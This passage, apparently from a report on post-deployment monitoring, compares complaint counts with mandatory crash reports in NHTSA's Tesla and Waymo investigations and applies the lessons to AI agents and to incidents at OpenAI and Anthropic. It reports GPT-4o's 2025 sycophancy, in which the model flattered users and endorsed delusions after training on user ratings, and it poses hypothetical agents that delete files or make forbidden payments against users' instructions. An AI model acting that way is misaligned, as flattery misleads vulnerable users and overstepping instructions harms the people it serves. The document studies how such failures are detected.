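*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that crash counts for automated vehicles cannot show which system is riskier without exposure data. The three rules above need different amounts of this data. Kakde and Chaudhuri's alarm needs the number of products in use in each period, the betting test needs only each group's share of use, and the reporting ratio needs neither. All three become harder to use when a company updates its agent every week.

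Frequent updates would weaken Kakde and Chaudhuri's alarm most, because its baseline required 36 months of complaints. An agent updated weekly would go through more than 150 versions in that time. An analyst could instead use the previous version's complaints per task as a baseline, but one week may produce very few complaints.

The reporting ratio is also unreliable when there are few complaints. Suppose agent A's 200 complaints are spread evenly over ten versions, and one complaint in 20 normally concerns deleted files. If one version has three such complaints among its 20, its ratio is 3. But even if all ten versions were sound, there would be a more than 50 percent chance that at least one had three or more. Combining all ten versions gives 12 deletion complaints out of 200, a ratio of only 1.2, which would not stand out.

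The betting test can raise a false alarm if it uses an outdated figure for a version's share of use. Suppose a new version is exactly as reliable as the old one and handles 10 percent of tasks in its first week, 40 percent in its second and 80 percent in its third. If users send 100 complaints a week, about 130 of the 300 will concern the new version. An analyst who still assumes a 10 percent share will expect only 30 and conclude that the new version has more than four times its fair share of complaints. With the correct share for each week, the expected number is also 130.

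Dai and colleagues consider changing shares fairly easy to handle, and mathematically they are, because the analyst just uses the current share for each bet. "Current" should mean the share on the day the agent misbehaved, since the user may not complain until weeks later. A viral post is harder to handle, because it can prompt many complaints about one version.

Outsiders have more trouble getting each version's share of tasks. A company knows when it released each version and how many tasks each one handled, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outside organisation would have almost nothing beyond the reports themselves. A company could also make the comparison much cleaner by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few weeks. It would then know both shares exactly, and the two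 groups should be about equally inclined to complain, at least until the new version makes the news.

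## Three Tesla investigations: complaint counts against crash reports

Tesla updates the driving software in cars already on the road, so counting complaints about it is hard in the same way as counting complaints about an AI agent that changes every week. Three of the defects office's investigations into this software relied on very different evidence. Owners sent more than a thousand complaints about cars that braked for no reason, a few dozen about cars that ran red lights or used the wrong lane, and none about cars that crashed in glare or dust. The office closed the braking case without a recall and raised the glare and dust case to an engineering analysis.

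Tesla's cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, Autopilot also steers within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and traffic lights. Despite its name, the FSD in these investigations is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### Braking with nothing ahead

The office opened a preliminary evaluation of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars on 16 February 2022. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), cites 354 complaints in nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. Owners reported what they called phantom braking, in which their cars braked at highway speed without warning, often several times in one drive.

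The office closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years later. In the typical incident described in the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car loses 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver presses the accelerator to override the braking. By then the case covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, and NHTSA counted no crashes or injuries among them.

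The opening document lists 354 complaints, but the closing document gives 314 for the day the case opened. The higher figure is not a typing error, because the opening document includes all 354 complaint numbers. Investigators may later have removed 40 complaints about something else, such as automatic emergency braking, a separate system that the closing document excludes. NHTSA does not explain the difference.

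After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 reports in all. The two totals add up to 26,913, so about 1,013 of the complaints to NHTSA were apparently in Tesla's records too. That is 86 percent of NHTSA's complaints but only 4 percent of Tesla's reports, so the complaints to NHTSA added very little to what Tesla already had.

The closing document also lists a total of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If these are the cars behind Tesla's reports, the reports averaged about seven per car and involved about 0.5 percent of the fleet.

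NHTSA closed the case mainly because the danger seemed low. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. Tesla had also released two updates aimed at unexpected braking, in February and March 2022. Reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The absence of crashes is strong evidence because there were so many reports. Suppose every incident had the same independent chance of causing a crash, and that someone would have reported any crash. If that chance were above about 1 in 8,600, the probability of at least one crash among 25,900 incidents would have been more than 95 percent. The assumption about reporting is the weaker one, since Tesla might never hear of a collision between two cars further back.

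### How publicity moved the count

Complaints began to climb in November 2021, days after Tesla recalled its FSD software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking. The Washington Post published an article about the complaints in early February 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that NHTSA received 34 complaints over 22 months, 107 over the next three months, and about 250 in the two weeks after the article. The weekly rate rose from about eight in the three months before the article to about 125 in the two weeks after it.

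The cars are unlikely to have become 15 times as prone to braking within two weeks. Most of the complaints the office cited when it opened the case had probably arrived after the article. The investigation then made news itself, and in a letter to Tesla on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) counted 758 complaints, more than twice as many as 11 weeks earlier.

Publicity does not fully explain the complaints, which were already rising before the article. In mid-2021 Tesla had started to remove radar from its driving software and rely on cameras alone, and NHTSA found that Tesla's own complaint and field data partly matched the timing of that change.

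The publicity also makes it hard to tell whether Tesla's updates worked. Tesla released them in the same weeks that news coverage was pushing complaints up, so the updates could have seemed to make the braking worse even if they helped. Complaints later fell, which could mean that the updates worked, or that owners had grown used to the problem or saw no point in writing again. A better measure would be how many times per thousand miles drivers pressed the accelerator to cancel braking, before and after each update. NHTSA's closing document has no such figure.

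### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA receives a complaint only if somebody decides to send one. It stopped relying on complaints to learn of serious crashes involving driving automation in June 2021, when it issued its crash-reporting order, which requires named companies to report those crashes.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). For a Level 2 system such as FSD, a company must report a crash on a public road if two conditions hold:

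- the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended
- someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car

The 30 seconds matter because a driver may grab the wheel just before impact, which turns the software off before the collision. The rules are stricter for cars that drive themselves without relying on a human driver. Their makers and operators must also report crashes that lead to a vehicle being towed away, and must report many less serious collisions monthly.

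The company has five calendar days to report after it receives "notice", which the order defines broadly enough to include an unverified customer allegation or news story. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Under the August 2021 version, companies had one day to file a first report and ten days to update it, according to *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Buchalter. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect in May 2023. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, removed the one-day deadline. Companies no longer have to file updates when they have nothing new to report, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes.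 Usually only one company now has to report each crash.

When NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect the reports, several organisations asked it to require more data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA left the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. It declined to require reports of near-misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to require total mileage, saying that the order was meant to give early warning rather than to compare companies, and that it could ask for mileage once it was investigating. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 systems, from about 43 manufacturers.

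The order would not have revealed phantom braking, because those cars did not crash. It also does not cover cases where a car runs a red light without hitting anything. For incidents like these, the office still depends on complaints, news reports and the manufacturer's answers to its questions.

### Red lights in Joppa

The office used both kinds of evidence to open a preliminary evaluation of FSD's traffic violations on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It cites 44 complaints and 14 crash-order and media reports, which together describe 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

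Eighteen complaints and one media report concerned red lights. In six crash-order reports, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured someone. In some cases the car seems to have stopped at the light and then driven off while it was still red. Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight from a turning lane.

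Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This probably strengthened the case more than another dozen complaints from around the country would have. Tired or distracted drivers can run red lights anywhere, so when the same software repeatedly fails at the same lights, the cause is more likely to be something about the place and the software. A known location also gives engineers somewhere to try to reproduce the failure, which nobody managed to do for the X-car skids. The office worked with Maryland's transport authority and state police on the incidents, and understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem at that intersection. But FSD might still misread similar lights elsewhere.

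Tesla says the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. The office accepts that this is how a Level 2 system works, so it is asking whether FSD acts too suddenly for an attentive driver to stop it. Some complainants wrote that they had no warning of what the car was about to do.

By 3 December 2025 the office had 62 complaints. Its letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), asks for the exposure data that the crash-reporting order does not collect. Tesla must give the miles driven each month with and without FSD engaged, and say whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed to it or received a free trial. For each incident, the office asks for the software version, the map version and the length of any warning. For each crash, it also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation.

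The case still appears to be open. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to describe its tests and software changes, and there has been no sign of a closure or an upgrade since then.

### Crashes that nobody complained about

Four crash-order reports led the office to open its investigation into poor visibility on 17 October 2024. It wanted to find out how FSD performs when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view. FSD has a feature that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes the office reviewed, the feature failed to detect common conditions or warned the driver only just before impact.

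On 18 March 2026 the office upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It learned of seven of the crashes from crash-order reports and two from Tesla. The accompanying list of owner complaints, NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), contains no complaints.

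A driver whose car brakes for a shadow knows at once that the software is wrong. But if the sun blinds both the driver and the cameras, and the car then hits something, the driver may blame the sun or themselves. They cannot easily complain that the car failed to warn them if they didn't know it should have.

The opening document for the engineering analysis, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), widens the case to 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for review. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. The next day it began work on an update to the warning feature. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The office did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

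In July 2026 the office sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, details of every crash in poor visibility, and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In another request, which connects this case with phantom braking, the office asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to stop cars braking needlessly in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. A system that brakes whenever its camera images are unclear will often brake for no reason. If engineers make it less cautious, complaints will fall, but the car may hit something it failed to recognise. Nobody has shown that Tesla's changes had this effect. Still, both investigations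 involve the removal of radar, and the office might have missed the connection if it had looked only at complaints.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including the ones on crashes and on "Radar Saves Us". This case also appears to still be open.

### Comparing the rates

The table gives the figures for the braking case when it closed, the traffic case when it opened and the visibility case when it was upgraded.

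| | Unexpected braking | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 2,882,566 | 2,410,002 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 44 | 0 |
| Complaints per 1,000 vehicles | 1.70 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Tesla's reports per complaint to NHTSA | 21.8 | Not published | No complaints to compare |
| Crashes | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| Crashes per million vehicles | 0 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 1 |
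| Result | Closed | Apparently open | Engineering analysis |

Owners complained about braking more than 100 times as often, per vehicle, as about traffic violations. Part of the gap arises because the 2.88 million vehicles in the traffic-violation rate include every Tesla that has been equipped with FSD, even if the owner tried it for a month and gave up. If only 500,000 owners used it regularly, the rate would be 0.088 complaints per thousand, nearly six times as high but still only about a twentieth of the braking rate.

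The office nevertheless took the rarer problems more seriously, as its risk grid would suggest, because they had injured people. All nine incidents in the visibility case were crashes, but that means little because most came from crash-order reports, which cover only crashes. Complaints are a fairer basis for comparison. Three of the 44 complaints about traffic violations (7 percent) involved a crash, and none of the 1,182 about braking did. Three is a small number, but at the same rate about 80 of the braking complaints would have involved a crash.

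Applying the braking ratio to the other cases would be a mistake. A driver whose car brakes repeatedly on the way to work has a reason to contact Tesla, but one whose car has just run a red light may prefer to keep quiet. Tesla might also find violations in its own driving data that no customer mentioned. At 21.8 reports per complaint, the 44 complaints about traffic violations would imply about 960 reports at Tesla. The office asked Tesla for the actual number in December 2025.

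### Late and missing crash reports

Crash reports also have gaps. During the visibility investigation, Tesla told the office that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. As a result, NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes for part of the period. Tesla may have held a recording of a crash, but a search would have missed it unless staff or software could identify it as one with FSD engaged. The nine crashes are therefore a minimum, and the rate of 3.7 per million could be too low by an unknown amount.

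The office had already noticed that some reports were late, and in August 2025 it opened an audit query, which checks whether a company has met its legal duties. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 Tesla reports, many of which reached the agency several months or more after the crash. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. One of the late reports concerns a crash that is now part of the visibility case. The query is meant to establish whether Tesla has still not reported other crashes.

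Other companies may have larger gaps that are harder to see. NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some cars send their manufacturer detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while others send little or nothing. A manufacturer whose cars send little or no data may never learn that a customer crashed with the system engaged. It will then report fewer crashes than a competitor with better records, even if its cars are no safer.

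In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to also collect mileage, the number of vehicles in use, and reports of incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations and cars blocking ambulances. They pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. They also criticised Tesla's own published safety statistics, which count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, rather than the 30 seconds used in the order.

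The senators are right that nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order alone. NHTSA replied that it can ask for mileage later. That is reasonable once an investigation is open, and the agency has done so in both FSD cases. But without mileage, the office has less information for deciding which investigations to open.

Outsiders know even less, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that does this regularly. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on three more deadly crashes from the federal records, and redactions again limited what the public could learn. Autopilot or FSD was engaged in these crashes but did not necessarily cause them,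 and readers would need the missing descriptions to tell whether it did.

### A petition with three videos

On 23 September 2026 the office received a petition to investigate Tesla's self-driving robotaxis, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and records the three social media reports, one complaint (possibly the petition itself) and no crashes.

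One complaint per 1,000 vehicles is about 65 times the rate in the traffic-violation case, but a rate based on one complaint is almost meaningless, and a taxi probably covers far more miles than a private car. The videos are more useful because, if they show the place and time, investigators can compare them with the school's hours and the car's record of its speed. The office opened a file on 9 October, which commits it only to deciding whether to investigate. Its 120 days to decide run out in late January 2027.

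### When fewer complaints mean a worse agent

The same tradeoff between needless caution and missed danger can arise with an AI agent. Suppose an agent asks for permission before it deletes files that look important. In a month it asks needlessly 10,000 times, and one in 20 of these requests leads to a complaint, for a total of 500. It also deletes 20 important files without asking, which leads to only one complaint because few users notice. The company responds to the complaints by making the agent less cautious. Needless requests fall by half, and total complaints drop from 501 to about 252, even though wrongful deletions double to 40.

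The company would avoid this mistake by counting the two kinds of failure separately and searching its agent logs for wrongful deletions instead of waiting for users to find them. It could also adopt something like the crash-reporting order's 30-second rule and record any serious loss in a folder where an agent had recently worked, whether or not the agent seemed to be at fault. The window would need to be much longer than 30 seconds, since a user may not open the folder for weeks.

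AI companies would have a labelling problem at least as serious as Tesla's. A car usually has sensors that detect a violent impact, but a wrongful deletion by an agent looks like any other deletion in a log. Unless an AI company can search for commands that went against the user's instructions, it could meet every reporting deadline and still miss most of the cases.

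## Recalls carried out by software update

Tesla changed its braking software in 2022 without a recall. In December 2023 it recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers watching the road, and sent them new software over the air. Two years later Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,067 driverless cars that might drive past stopped school buses, and also sent them new software. After both recalls, similar incidents happened in cars with the update, and NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate.

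A software fix may remove only one of several causes of a problem, and the next update can change the code again, whereas a new part that replaces a cracked steering part stays in the car.

### Autopilot and drivers who stopped watching

The defects office began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), staff reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or a mistake by another driver. The other 467 were of three kinds:

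- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road, and left the road.
- In 111, the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal. Owners had complained to NHTSA about only 12 of the 467, so most of the evidence came from mandatory crash reports, news stories and Tesla itself.

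The office could not simply compare Tesla's crash count with those of other manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Most other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes. So the office looked at what the drivers had done. It could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In 82 percent of 135 incidents, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second.

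These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. The office concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and that this made Tesla an outlier. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The office called the result foreseeable misuse, like the overloading of pickups in the wheel case.

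Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

### What the Autopilot update changed

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy in five parts. Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It tightened the attention checks just after a driver engaged Autopilot, and also near traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. To address drivers switching off the steering by accident, Tesla also let drivers engage Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. In this mode, turning the wheel also switched off the cruise control, and the car slowed noticeably as a signal for the driver to take over.

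But on cars already on the road, this last feature was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. By the end of 2025 Tesla had repaired 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is far above the average for vehicle recalls, but the repaired cars presumably include some whose owners never turned the feature on.

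The defects office opened its recall query on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the engineering analysis. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental disengagement. The opening document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists no owner complaints. NHTSA's testers had covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software.

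The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but they are not enough to tell whether it helped. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year or so to August 2023, about 18 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall began, the rate was fewer than five a month. It would be wrong to credit the update with the whole difference, because many cars did not have it at first, the count was preliminary and some crash reports arrive late. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and the office asked Tesla for those figures broken down by week.

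Tesla also kept changing the software. It adjusted the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after the recall, and it released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. The office asked why those updates were not part of the recall. They also make it harder for the office to tell whether the recall worked, because a fall in wet-road crashes could be due to the recall or to the separate updates.

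Tesla's last answer was due on 28 August 2024, according to an extension memo from NHTSA (2024). The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, so the query is probably still open after more than two and a half years.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. News reports led the defects office to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

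The school district in Austin, Texas, then went back through video from its bus cameras, which record vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and had asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would do so and whether it had a software fix.

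Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software release dated 20 August led its cars to sometimes drive on after stopping for a school bus. Waymo had long designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a stopped car then sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way. Engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. Waymo sent the fix to all its cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident it attributes to the fault. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

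Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo only began sending it out that day and some of the cars may not have received it yet. The district had counted 20 violations by 11 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). At least two more incidents happened in January, by which time every car had the fix.

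The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes one of the January incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

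The car moved off because of a wrong answer, not because it calculated that it was blocking the bus, so the November fix may have worked as intended here. But a parent at the bus stop would have seen the same violation. Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any occurred before the August release, those must also have had another cause. Waymo's recall report covers one fault condition, but the violations the cameras recorded evidently had several causes.

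### The second investigation of Waymo

On 6 November 2026 the defects office closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public version of the opening document. The query will also examine what caused the incidents after the fix.

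"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and roughly eight months of school have followed. If there were 30 violations before the fix and 40 after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 15 to five, a large improvement that still left children at risk.

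Waymo has defended the update by a different standard, saying the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could well be true. When a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January, five human drivers passed it too, four of them before the Waymo car. But a robotaxi can pass buses less often than people do and still have a fault that its maker could repair. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, although the first incident in its recall report did not lead to a citation either.

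The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026 and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Waymo evidently kept driving during school hours, because the Austin district asked it again in January to stop. The company has been willing to restrict its cars in other cases. According to NHTSA, when Waymo recalled its cars in 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, it had no new code ready, so it limited freeway driving in the meantime. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

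Some software recalls satisfy the defects office. In June 2026 it closed an engineering analysis of power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after the company recalled the cars and sent a remote fix, according to Quartz's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering probe recall* (2026). Owners' complaints had started the case. Drivers notice at once when the steering becomes heavy, so the office could have expected more complaints if the fix had failed.

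### Whether to call an update a recall

Waymo filed its recall report 23 days after the last car received the fix. It owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected that the word "recall" is outdated for an over-the-air update. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot under NHTSA investigation doubts recall remedy* (2024) put both "recall" and "fix" in quotation marks.

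The objection has some force, because to most people a recall means taking the car back. A headline about two million recalled Teslas may alarm owners who don't have to do anything, or lead them to ignore the next recall, which might require a visit to a garage. If every safety improvement brings such a headline, companies also have a reason to delay improvements or pass them off as routine.

A manufacturer's legal duties in a recall are the same wherever the repair happens. Tesla tells its service centres that an update installed by the customer can complete a recall. The recall report also gives outsiders something to check. Waymo had to report which release caused the fault and when the last car received the fix, and NHTSA used that date to separate the earlier violations from the later ones. Notifying owners still matters when part of the remedy is a setting they have to turn on, as with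 Autopilot.

A name such as "safety update" would mislead fewer people than "recall", and little would be lost if companies' duties stayed the same. But companies might use the milder name to argue for weaker duties, and regulators might then not be told why an update was made. No recall report explained Tesla's separate updates for wet roads and turning lanes, so NHTSA had to ask for the reasons afterwards.

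### Checking a fix to an AI agent

NHTSA could question Waymo's remedy because it knew how many cars there were and when each had received the new software. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers has equally good information, but it cannot count or update copies of the model that customers download and run themselves. Other companies may also build the model into their own products, with different instructions and tools. A fix that works in one product may fail in another, even though both use the same version of the model.

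An equivalent of Austin's bus cameras is harder to find for AI agents. The cameras recorded violations whether or not anyone complained, and the car on 12 January had no passenger to complain. The rule about stopped school buses is also the same for every driver, so the video is enough to show a violation. A bank records the payments an agent makes, but it cannot tell whether the user had forbidden them. Outsiders can catch an agent only when it breaks a rule they know about, for example by entering an account it has no permission to use. For most other misbehaviour, someone has to compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions in the agent log.

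That comparison would have to cover many tasks. Suppose a shopping agent makes a forbidden payment in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the company releases a fix. If the fix did nothing, the company would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no forbidden payments in the next 30,000 tasks, so it would have to check at least that many to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. If it relied on complaints, and only one affected user in 50 complained, it would need 1.5 million tasks without a complaint to be equally confident.

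Even then, the result would apply only to the version the company had checked. A new release introduced Waymo's fault, and a later update to an agent could likewise bring back the forbidden payments. Before releasing each new version, the company would need to rerun the tasks that had gone wrong.

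## AI products changed after user complaints

OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit have each changed an AI product within days or weeks of users' complaints, and enough dates are on record to time their responses. Only Replit's case involved an agent that took a forbidden action. OpenAI's concerned ChatGPT's tone, and Anthropic's concerned faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which also power its coding agent, Claude Code. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested their changes and seen nothing alarming before users noticed that something was wrong.

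### GPT-4o: an update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version showed what AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

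OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, together with other changes, had weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

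Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, but some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update.

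A trial with more users would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people liked these answers too much. Complaints have the same weakness, since a user may be pleased when ChatGPT praises a reckless plan. The people at greatest risk, such as those whose delusions ChatGPT endorsed, were probably among the least likely to complain. VentureBeat (2025) reported concern from AI experts and former executives as well as users, and many of them had presumably recognised a pattern without being harmed by it. NHTSA accepts complaints from people who don't own the car, and this case is a good argument for AI companies to accept them from people other than the affected user.

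OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI does not say when the first complaint arrived or how many complaints persuaded it, but nobody outside the trial had the update before 24 April, so it took at most three days to recognize the problem.

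OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. Some users may get to try updates early, and OpenAI said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The promise about testers' judgement is probably the most useful, since a sycophancy test can only catch the same fault again. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would need to have concerns before it blocked a release.

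### Anthropic in 2025: three faults at once

Anthropic took weeks to work out what was wrong because the complaints had three causes. The dates below come from its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September, reaching every platform by 18 September |
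| A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not published | Opus affected until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 5 percent of normal answers and 20 percent of answers from the wrong servers draw complaints. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises from 5 percent to 5.12 percent, a change too small to notice. If 16 percent of requests do, the rate rises to 7.4 percent.

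On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

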